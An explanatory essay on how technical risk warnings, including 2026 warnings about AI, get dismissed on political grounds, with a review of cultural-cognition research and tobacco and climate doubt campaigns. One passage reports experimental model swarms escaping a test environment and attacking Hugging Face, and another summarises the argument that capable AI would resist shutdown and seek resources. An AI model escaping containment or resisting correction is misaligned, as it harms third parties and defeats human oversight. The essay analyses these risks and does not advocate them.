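# Political dismissal of technical risk warnings and the reception of AI risk arguments

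## What does it mean to dismiss a technical warning on political grounds?

A risk claim is a statement that a technology or activity could cause a particular harm, along with a mechanism or a likelihood. Engineers make risk claims about dams, epidemiologists about viruses, and computer scientists about artificial intelligence. Political dismissal means rejecting such a claim because of its source, its supporters or its policy implications, without addressing the evidence for it. People have alleged political dismissal in disputes over nuclear winter, climate change and the origin of COVID-19, and more recently over whether advanced AI could escape human control.

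An exchange from September 2026 is a fairly pure example of dismissing a technical warning on political grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay dated 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked AI developers to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the result. The second was that a swarm of experimental OpenAI models had broken out of its testing environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code, though nobody had asked it to. Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Two days after the essay, US President Donald Trump responded on social media that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", as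 reported by Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In the posts Scribner quotes, Trump mentions neither the attack on Hugging Face nor AI's part in building AI.

### Four grounds for rejecting a risk claim

Someone who rejects a risk claim can object to its evidence, its source, its supporters or its policy implications. All four kinds of objection appear in the AI debate.

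Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the evidence. In a 2024 interview she called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Whether or not she is right, her reason concerns AI, so a defender of the claim can reply with arguments about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview alongside an objection to the source of the warnings, from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and saw the talk of existential threat as a diversion by people with heavy investments in AI companies.

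Some people dismiss a warning because of the people or causes associated with it. Trump suggested that the people calling for limits on AI had also warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). The remaining political ground for dismissing a warning is what would follow if it were true. Trump argued that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States, and that only China was happy about the campaign for such limits.

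Dismissing a technical warning on political grounds means objecting to who makes it, who supports it or what policies it implies, instead of answering its evidence. Two things look like political dismissal but don't fit this definition.

Rejecting a remedy without disputing the hazard is ordinary policy reasoning. Sacks also argued that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could control the pace of AI themselves, with no new regulatory framework. A person could accept everything Amodei wrote about swarms and still agree with Sacks on that point. The argument about China is ordinary policy reasoning too when it is used to oppose a law. It becomes political dismissal when someone offers it as a reason to think the hazard does not exist, because the drawbacks of a remedy have no bearing on whether the hazard is real. Trump's posts mix objections to the remedy with denial of the hazard.

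The other is source discounting, which means giving a claim less weight because of the interests or record of the person making it. This can be reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered the same essay by listing Amodei's commercial interests: Anthropic was winning the AI race, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thought the regulation Amodei proposed would favour it. Karpf believed Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, but he did not think Amodei was fit to design the rules.

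Most critics give more than one kind of reason. In the same interview, Mitchell also made a point about consequences, that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from things that matter more now. "Political dismissal" therefore describes particular arguments better than it describes people, and a single remark rarely shows that a critic has no answer to the evidence. Gebru's suspicion of AI investors is political dismissal if it is her only response to the hazard, but something milder if she also argues against the mechanism.

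### Universalism and the genetic fallacy

The classic argument for giving evidence this privileged place is in *The Normative Structure of Science* by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), which describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. One of them, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by "preestablished impersonal criteria", by which Merton meant its fit with observation and with previously confirmed knowledge. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities are irrelevant. As an example, Merton observed that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the process for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, which was devised by Fritz Haber, a chemist of Jewish descent.

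Merton knew that scientists break the norm. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Haber and Max Planck, signed a wartime manifesto, and in the dispute that followed, German, French and English scholars accused one another of nationalistic bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton also quotes a blunt form of the objection to allies from Bernhard Rust, the Nazi education minister. Rust said that his government had removed Marxist scholars as partisans of a political doctrine, not as representatives of science.

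Yet Merton thought that the wartime accusations confirmed the norm, although they also broke it. Calling someone's science biased is an insult only among people who think science should be unbiased. Similarly, people who call a warning a hoax are accusing someone of faking the evidence, and so they concede that evidence should decide the matter.

Universalism suits people who can check a claim for themselves. A senator or a newspaper reader usually cannot and has to rely partly on the source, so some discounting is sensible. But either would commit the genetic fallacy by inferring that a claim is false (or true) from where it came from. C. S. Lewis mocked a common version of this fallacy in a 1941 essay and called it Bulverism. The Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent came to be wrong. A juror who learns that a witness took money has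 good reason to set the testimony aside, but would need more evidence to conclude that it is false.

People who sympathise with a rejected warning can make the reverse mistake of treating a bad argument against it as evidence for it. A bad argument against a claim leaves the claim as well supported as it was before, so Trump's remark about angels does not show that Amodei was right.

### Three questions to keep apart

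Disputes about dismissed warnings tend to run three questions together:

1. Did people reject the warning for political reasons?
2. Was the warning right?
3. Did the rejection change what anyone did?

The first question requires evidence about arguments and motives, and the second requires evidence about the hazard. The third is about what would have happened otherwise, and is usually the hardest to answer.

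In the September exchange, Trump's reply was largely political by the definition above. The administration and Anthropic were already at odds before the essay appeared; Scribner notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Whether Amodei was right was still unknown in early December 2026. The 6–12 months he gave run from March to September 2027, and he feared a capability, which could exist without anyone seeing it used.

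The effect of Trump's post varies across the steps of Amodei's plan. The first step was to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, so a presidential post could not stop it there. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and some forms of that need government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. A hostile president can block much of the second and third steps. But Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office in 2025, when he revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight, according to ABC News. He might well have refused the same plan from a messenger he liked, in which case his refusal mattered but his insult to Amodei made no difference.

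A warning that people dismiss on political grounds can still be a false alarm, where the hazard does not exist or is far smaller than claimed. People can also reject a true warning with a careful, honest argument that is mistaken.

### What would count as evidence of political dismissal

Critics seldom say that they are rejecting a warning for its politics, so an observer has to infer it. The easiest sign to spot is that a critic discusses the motives of the people giving the warning and not how the harm would happen. If every remark about people is removed from the posts that Scribner quotes, the remaining claims are that the government already has criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that the United States leads China. Neither claim bears on whether a swarm of AI agents could do what Amodei feared. However, a social media post leaves little room to discuss how a harm would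 happen, and a critic may have done so elsewhere.

Criticizing the people who warn is not always a way of avoiding their evidence, either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) himself complained of "doomerism", meaning warnings, loudest in 2023 and 2024, that borrowed the language of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. His complaint is partly about tone and partly about missing evidence.

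The test must also apply to dismissals of people who think the alarm about AI is excessive. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that it was, and a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for his company's chips. Anyone who rejects Huang's opinion for that reason alone is dismissing him the same way Trump dismissed Amodei.

A stronger sign of political dismissal is a standard of proof that changes with the source. Karpf expects readers to judge Amodei's essay this way. Those who think of Amodei as the good AI executive will see responsible leadership in it, and those who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism. A proper test would attribute the same claim to different speakers.

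The two replies to Amodei show why suspicion of motives alone is a poor guide to whether a warning is correct. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes in full Trump's question about when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump finds the proposals suspicious because they would ruin Amodei's company, while Karpf finds them suspicious because they would help it. Each position is consistent on its own. But a warning that costs the speaker money ordinarily earns some credit for that, and a critic who would be suspicious whether the proposals helped or hurt the company is not using their financial effect as evidence.

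Another sign is that opinions change when a party leader speaks. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a leader's signal to followers about what position to take. If views on a technical matter shift soon after such a signal and no new evidence has appeared, the followers are probably responding to the leader. Stan reports that after Trump's posts, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. This pattern is consistent with an elite cue but doesn't establish one, because everyone involved may have held the same view a week earlier. Only measurements of opinion from before and after the posts can show a change. The theory of cultural cognition holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, so a party split can also arise without a leader speaking.

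The best evidence is probably a private view that contradicts the public one, as when a minister calls a hazard imaginary on television but prepares for it in a memo. Such records tend to emerge late, if at all. Conduct can serve as evidence instead, and Karpf uses it against Amodei, who he judges is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

A government can seem to deny a warning it believes, however, when its statements concern different hazards. On 14 September a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry answered the American calls for a slowdown by criticising "fear-mongering". The day before, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangers the country's national security. The two statements are compatible because the minister was writing about foreign powers using AI to threaten social order, which is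 a different hazard from the one Amodei described.

### The argument for existential risk from AI

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by using it to create a deadly pathogen. The argument for the second, which is more prominent in the literature, runs roughly as follows. It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, so a system may pursue a goal that its builders did not intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, acquires resources, becomes more capable and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system will probably pursue those things too. An AI that can improve AI may pass human ability quickly, because each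 improvement helps with the next. When people notice a problem and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it will tend to resist. If by then it is far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in computer systems, they will probably fail to stop it and may not get a second chance.

A critic can dispute any of these steps on the evidence, as Mitchell does when she expects a superintelligent system to care about human values. The evidence has also changed. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues described rapid self-improvement as a theoretical possibility, and by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that it had started to happen across the industry. He read the Hugging Face attack as a case of misaligned goals in systems still too weak to do great damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the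 dice with fixed odds. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a warning about AI is harder to judge in hindsight than one about an asteroid, because developers who heed it may prevent the failures that would have confirmed it.

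## Why do people reject warnings that clash with their politics?

Most people who hear a technical warning cannot check it, so they judge it by other things, such as who is speaking, what the speaker wants done and what their friends think. Since the 1980s, anthropologists, psychologists and political scientists have studied how political values influence that judgement, mostly by asking Americans about climate change. They have often found that people rate evidence more highly when it suits their side, but researchers still disagree about why. People may want to stay in good standing with their group, or those on different sides may simply start with different beliefs and trust different sources.

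### Values and the choice of dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky began this line of work with *Risk and Culture* (1982). They wanted to know why Americans had become so afraid of pollution and technology when people were living longer. They argued that no society can attend to every danger at once. Each one picks some dangers to worry about, and the choice helps hold the group together and settle who deserves blame. People who already distrust big business, for example, will look hardest for the hazards it causes.

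Douglas had earlier sorted ways of life by how far rank and fixed roles govern what a person may do and by how far the group comes before the individual. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues turned these into two survey scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with statements such as that the government interferes far too much in everyday life (an individualist view) or that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights (a hierarchical one).

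Most of the research compares two of the resulting groups. Hierarchical individualists admire commerce, industry and the people who run them, while egalitarian communitarians tend to see commerce and industry as sources of unfair inequality. The theory of cultural cognition predicts that hierarchical individualists will doubt environmental and technological hazards and that egalitarian communitarians will readily believe in them, because a hazard that everyone accepts becomes a reason to restrict industry.

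Kahan calls the mechanism identity-protective cognition. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, explains it by what individuals stand to gain or lose from their beliefs. One person's beliefs about climate change have no meaningful effect on how much climate change will harm that person. But if friends, relatives and colleagues treat a position on climate change as a sign of loyalty, someone who takes the opposite position can lose support they depend on. Each person therefore has an incentive to believe what the group believes, whether or not it is true. Kahan and colleagues think people do this unconsciously, by picking up cues such as a speaker's apparent values.

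They also think it is rare. On most questions of risk, people find out what the experts think and accept it, much as they do with a car mechanic. Americans do not split into cultural camps over the side effects of antibiotics or the hazards of power lines. They split only when a position on a factual question has come to mark which group a person belongs to.

### The white male effect and the choice of experts

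Surveys had long found that white men worry less than women and minorities about hazards as different as pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. Differences in education do not explain this, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues measured the worldviews of 1,800 people to see whether values could explain this "white male effect". They found that gender and race influenced risk perception only in combination with worldviews that assign different roles to men and women or to different races. In their interpretation, the unworried white men are mostly hierarchical and individualist, and are defending activities that give them status. Kahan and colleagues stressed that women, African Americans and egalitarian white men also become defensive when a claim about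 danger threatens their own roles.

This was a survey, so it cannot show that the values came first. The scales also include questions about government and equality, and it is not very surprising that people who dislike government interference see fewer hazards for the government to deal with.

An experiment in Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, avoids the first problem. About 1,500 American adults read the credentials of an invented scientist, who had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants then read a passage in which the scientist described climate change as an established risk, while others read one in which the same scientist called the evidence unsettled. All participants then judged whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

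When a scientist warned of climate change, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept the scientist as an expert. When the scientist expressed doubt, egalitarian communitarians were more than 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to accept the scientist as an expert. Kahan and colleagues ran the same test with scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and concealed handguns, and people's values again affected whom they accepted as experts. If people count as experts only those who agree with them, each side will honestly believe that most experts are on its side. Neither side had a better record overall, because the National Academy's reports supported egalitarians on the climate but not on nuclear waste, which the academy thought could safely be buried deep underground.

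These very large differences come close to political dismissal as defined earlier, since the credentials stayed the same and only the conclusion changed. However, they are differences in how people rated a speaker, and the main dispute in this field is whether they also reveal a motive.

### Disliked remedies

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it. Troy Campbell told Duke Today (2014), Duke University's news site, that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." On this account, Republicans are sceptical of climate science partly because the best-known answers to climate change are taxes and regulation.

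In the best-known of their experiments, participants read a scientific forecast of warming over the 21st century along with a proposed policy. When the policy involved taxes or regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expected. When the policy relied on new technology and the free market, 55% did, according to IFLScience. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. Campbell and Kay also looked for a topic on which liberals would dislike the remedy, and chose violent home break-ins. Supporters of gun control thought that break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This suggests that the tendency is not limited to conservatives.

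The weakness of these experiments is their small size. Each had between 120 and 188 participants, only some of whom were Republicans. If 25 Republicans had read each version of the climate text, the 95% confidence interval around the 33-point difference would run from about 8 to 58 points. An effect probably exists, but the experiment gives little indication of whether it is modest or huge.

Other researchers have looked for the same pattern. In a study that Graham Dixon of Ohio State University discussed with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he and two co-authors found that conservatives became more accepting of climate change when a message highlighted free-market solutions. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed 458 Democrats, 165 independents and 433 Republicans, and in all three groups people who believed in climate change more strongly were more likely to support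 a climate policy. The belief may produce the support, as is usually assumed, but Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that the same correlation would appear if people who opposed the policy had talked themselves out of the belief.

The largest relevant experiment concerned geoengineering, deliberate, large-scale intervention in the environment to offset warming. Kahan and colleagues recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read an article that the researchers had put together from real papers and attributed to an invented journal. According to the article, carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, and even strict limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts.

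Before the article, each participant read one of three news stories:

- a society of geophysicists responds to the findings by calling for tighter limits on emissions;
- the same society calls for more investment in geoengineering instead, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air;
- a town board makes property developers pay for traffic lights (the control).

The geophysicists accepted the article's findings in both climate stories, so readers had equally good grounds to trust it after either one. Yet hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations more valid after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the emissions story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations less valid.

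The groups came closer together, as the theory predicts, but about half of the convergence came from egalitarians losing confidence in sound evidence. Kahan and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap was about as wide after the geoengineering story as after the story about traffic lights. In the American sample, the emissions story had widened the gap. This suggests that a welcome remedy merely avoids the added division that a disliked one causes. The gap in concern about climate change itself, unlike the gap in ratings of the article, did not vary significantly with the story.

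Readers may also have reacted to the pictures as much as to the remedy. The emissions story showed smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story showed futuristic machines.

The experiment also tested a worry among climate campaigners that talk of a technical fix would make people complacent. Concern about climate change was instead slightly higher, by 0.13 standard deviations, after the geoengineering story than after the control.

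A jump from 22% to 55% corresponds to roughly 0.9 standard deviations, about five times the shift among hierarchical individualists in the geoengineering experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things. Still, the geoengineering experiment had a much larger sample, and a much smaller effect is common when researchers follow up a striking result from a small study.

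### Motivated numeracy and its replications

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reported that skill at interpreting evidence could make people more likely to misjudge it, so better education may not help.

Their test used a kind of table that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* has an example with fictional data on gun control:

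| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Someone who looks only at the first column will see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The correct method is to compare the shares in the last column, which participants have to calculate themselves. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these data support gun control.

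Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave some participants a table like this about a treatment for skin rashes. People with high numeracy, meaning skill with quantitative information, did much better than the rest. Other participants got the same numbers, presented as the results of a gun ban, and their answers split along political lines. The split was widest among the most numerate. The researchers favoured the explanation that people accept the quick, wrong answer when they like it, but when they dislike it, those with the skill look harder and find the right one.

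This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a better-informed public will judge warnings better. It became famous but has not held up well. In an early challenge, Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also reported finding the effect again in a large online sample.

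Later attempts by other teams to reproduce the result mostly failed. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, chose their analysis in advance and used a large sample, but did not find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, an article on how philosophers should interpret the effect, lists three more teams that did not find it.

The most thorough attempt is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). It tested five contentious issues on a large probability sample of Americans, which represents the population better than internet volunteers do. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not they liked the answer, so the results did not support the claim that skill with numbers widens the political split. But people were still more accurate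 when the correct answer suited their politics, even after allowing for their prior beliefs.

Even the basic slant does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, all disputed between the parties at the time. Among 1,114 participants, the two parties did equally well on every topic, although the researchers had predicted a difference before they collected the data.

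### An explanation without motives

In a 2019 review, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change has another explanation. People may be trying to get the right answer but start with different beliefs and trust different sources, which would lead them to judge the same evidence differently even if nobody were protecting an identity.

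Some arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose that two people read a scientist's statement that a hazard is real. Both think there is an 80% chance that someone with these credentials is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise, they think, the scientist's statements are no better than the toss of a coin. The two readers differ only in their prior belief, *p*, which is the probability they gave to the hazard before reading. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the scientist is reliable, given the statement, is

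0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2 × 0.5)

This comes to 88% for a reader who started out 90% sure that the hazard was real, and 44% for one who started out 10% sure. The two readers now have very different opinions of the scientist, although they read the same credentials and reasoned in the same way. People reason this way all the time. For example, a doctor who announced that smoking was harmless would lose most patients' trust without changing many minds about smoking.

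The gap in this example is smaller than the gaps in Kahan's experiment on invented scientists, but different assumptions would make it larger. That experiment therefore cannot show whether people were protecting their group or making an ordinary inference about who is likely to be right. The same calculation also raises the doubtful reader's belief in the hazard from 10% to 50%, even though that reader now trusts the scientist less. The other reader's belief rises from 90% to 99%, so the two disagree much less about the hazard than before.

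Kahan responds that a prior belief should determine where a person starts, but not how much weight they give new evidence. Someone who weighs evidence by whether it fits a conclusion could never find out that the conclusion was wrong. This is a fair objection to people who judge evidence only in this way, but as the example shows, anyone who is unsure about a source has good reason to consider how plausible its statements are. Kahan can also argue that the different starting beliefs came from earlier motivated reasoning, which may be true but is hard to test with a single experiment.

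In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) measured people's prior beliefs and controlled for them in three studies. Political identity still had an effect. More sophisticated thinkers relied more heavily on their prior beliefs, but they were not more swayed by their political identity. This could explain the original numeracy study's result, because people's prior beliefs about gun control line up closely with their politics.

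These results suggest that differences in prior beliefs explain some of the slant, but probably not all of it. Prior beliefs may also explain some of what remains, since a survey of people's beliefs about an issue may not measure their beliefs about the sources.

### Telling people what the experts agree on

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a simple remedy, which is to tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. If people mainly lack information about whom to trust, this should bring the sides together. If they are protecting an identity, those who dislike the message should find a reason to dismiss it.

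Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan reported in 2012 that people who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change became more accepting of climate science. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012) blog called their work "a really cool paper" and set it beside Kahan's finding that people of different outlooks have different ideas of what the experts think. Kahan later became more critical. In 2017, he reanalysed the data from another well-known consensus experiment, whose researchers had reported that the message raised belief in climate change and, through that, support for action. According to Kahan, the message changed people's estimates of how many scientists agree but little else, and their belief in climate change and support for action did not differ significantly from the control group's. Kahan also pointed out that campaigners had been publicising the consensus for years while Americans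 remained divided.

The best recent evidence partly supports both sides. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested messages on 10,527 people. The standard message substantially corrected people's estimates of how far scientists agree, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Its effects on beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10) and on worry (about 0.05) were much smaller, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. With an effect of 0.10, a randomly chosen person who saw the message would have a stronger belief than a randomly chosen person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

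Kahan was right that the message mainly changes people's estimate of the scientific consensus. But it worked better on people with right-leaning views and on people with less trust in climate scientists, largely because more of them had underestimated the consensus. It therefore narrows the political gap, though only slightly. Identity-protective cognition implies the opposite, that the message should fail or even backfire among people whose politics it conflicts with.

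Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that a consensus message changes what people think of climate scientists as well as what they believe about the climate. This fits the account in which people judge the facts and the reliability of the source together. The effect may also extend beyond online surveys. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports that beliefs shifted after research assistants read a script to people on their doorsteps, though the study had only 158 participants.

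Other approaches have done no better. Across 76 American experiments on climate attitudes, with 76,033 participants in total, the average intervention moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. No type of intervention clearly beat the others, and Republicans responded about as much as Democrats. The interventions changed beliefs more easily than support for policies. Rode and Ditto (2021) suggest one reason is that people on different sides disagree about values and the remedies' effects on society, as well as about the facts.

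Tailoring messages to conservative values has had mixed results at best. In a large preregistered experiment, environmental messages that appealed to values such as group loyalty did not reduce the political divide. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a large new American experiment, cites a 2025 study in which tailored messages failed to change conservatives' trust in scientists.

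### Effect sizes and one person's motives

Political values clearly affect which experts people believe, and this is the field's largest and best-supported result. There is also good evidence that politics slants how people read data, though not on every topic. Solution aversion is plausible, and several teams have found some support for it, but its size is uncertain and the largest experiment points to a small effect. There is little reason left to believe that skill with numbers makes people more partisan. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few long-running controversies, so the effects may not be the same size for a newer issue such as AI.

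Even a large effect is weak evidence about any one person. In Campbell and Kay's study, 78% of Republicans doubted the forecast after reading about taxes and regulation, and 45% doubted it after reading about the free market. If those figures are exactly right, somewhere between 42% and 71% of the doubters in the first group would have accepted the forecast had it come with the other policy, and the rest would have doubted it anyway. Nothing in the data shows which doubters were which, so an observer who accused any one of them of solution aversion could easily be wrong.

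The doubters who did react to the remedy may have been using it to judge the source, rather than engaging in wishful thinking. A Republican who reads a forecast alongside a call for a carbon tax may infer, perhaps reasonably, that the forecaster is on the left and has exaggerated. The experimenter can't distinguish this inference from wishful thinking.

Politicians' motives are even harder to infer. Participants in an anonymous survey have little reason to hide what they think, although some may give the answer that supports their party. A president speaks to allies, rivals and voters, and may deny a hazard in public without having formed any view of it. Trump answered Amodei's warning by saying that limits on AI would please China. Solution aversion could explain that answer, but so could tactics or a sincere belief that the danger was small. An experimenter would separate these explanations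 by giving the same person the same warning with a different remedy. For a public figure, the closest substitute is to find an occasion when another speaker raised the same hazard, or when it was tied to another policy, and see whether the answer changed.

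## How do institutions and campaigns make a warning look political?

Most technical warnings never become political, and as late as 1997 the American parties barely differed even on climate change. People can reject a warning out of loyalty to their side only after someone has tied it to the other side. Companies can pay for a campaign that makes the science look unsettled, party leaders can take positions that their followers copy and their opponents reject, and scientists can declare that the people giving the warning are not doing science. All of these can be hard to tell from honest scientific disagreement, but each tends to leave its own evidence.

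### The tobacco campaign

Manufactured doubt is an organised campaign to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. The best-documented example is the tobacco industry's campaign, which began in December 1953. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939 and that stronger evidence followed in 1950. By late 1953, newspapers were also covering experiments on mice. On 14 December, the president of the American Tobacco Company gathered the heads of the biggest cigarette makers at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

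Hill & Knowlton's president, John Hill, advised the tobacco companies against simply denying the findings. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he reasoned that a denial would look self-interested but a call for more research would not. So the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research, and Hill & Knowlton ran it for them. They announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached about 43 million people, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document from later litigation that reproduces the text. In the advertisement, the companies said that experts disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one of them. They also promised money for research.

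The companies then funded scientists and drew attention to those who doubted the link. Journalists who wanted to be fair quoted both sides, and a smoker reading their articles could reasonably conclude that the experts were divided. Few people had to lie. A scientist could take the money, do competent work, sincerely doubt the link, and still be useful to the companies.

The sugar industry used the method before cigarette makers did. In 1943 it set up a research foundation to support its position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

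Historians can be confident about the purpose because whistleblowers and lawsuits brought out the companies' own papers. A Hill & Knowlton memo from 24 December 1953, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, refers to "a serious problem of public relations". The most famous line, "Doubt is our product", comes from a later memo in the records of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*. The memo's unknown author called doubt the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a legal settlement in 1998 dissolved the research committee's successor and two other industry bodies, and that a court ruling in 2006 barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them.

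### From tobacco to climate change

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that a few scientists carried these methods into environmental disputes. According to Hulme's *My 2010 'Climate Book of the Year'*, the book began at a conference in Bavaria in 2004, when Oreskes mentioned the hostile emails and phone calls that had followed an essay on the scientific consensus about climate change. Conway asked who was behind them and recognised the names, because the same people had attacked a chemist who studied the ozone layer.

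The book follows four physicists: Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had received large sums for research from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that started by defending Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. The institute also disputed nuclear winter and later became prominent in denying global warming. Between them, the four men also challenged the science on second-hand smoke, acid rain and the ozone hole. The press quoted them as experts, and politicians cited them as a reason to wait.

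In these later disputes the doubters also attacked scientists' motives. In *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, 2011), the historian Spencer Weart traced this tactic to Singer, who suggested in 1989 that scientists who warned about the ozone layer wanted prestige, research grants and the feeling of saving the world. Weart thought scientists had never before used such accusations systematically against a whole research community, even over tobacco. The accusation makes a finding about the atmosphere look like a group's self-interested claim. Critics of AI companies now similarly accuse the companies of exaggerating the risk for gain.

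Most academic reviewers accepted that the four physicists had misrepresented the science. Scholars mainly disputed how much difference this made. Oreskes and Conway wrote that the long delays before governments acted were "prima facie empirical evidence that doubt-mongering worked". Reiner Grundmann, whose review Hulme summarises, replied that policy never follows directly from scientific evidence, so the delays may have had other causes. This objection is a good one because cutting carbon emissions is expensive and requires many countries to cooperate, and governments have also moved slowly in countries where organised denial was much weaker than in the United States. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that people who expect science to settle a political question give their opponents a reason to attack the science, because the opponents can then win by making it look uncertain.

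Scholars also disagree about the physicists' motives. Oreskes and Conway attribute the physicists' behaviour to a belief in free markets so strong that they could not accept evidence of harm that markets would not correct. This is close to what Campbell and Kay call solution aversion. Neil Maher, another of the historians in Hamblin's roundtable, wanted more evidence for Oreskes and Conway's explanation. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed many of the same sceptics and found that they were mostly physicists or empiricists who distrusted computer models, so they had a scientific reason for doubt as well as a political one.

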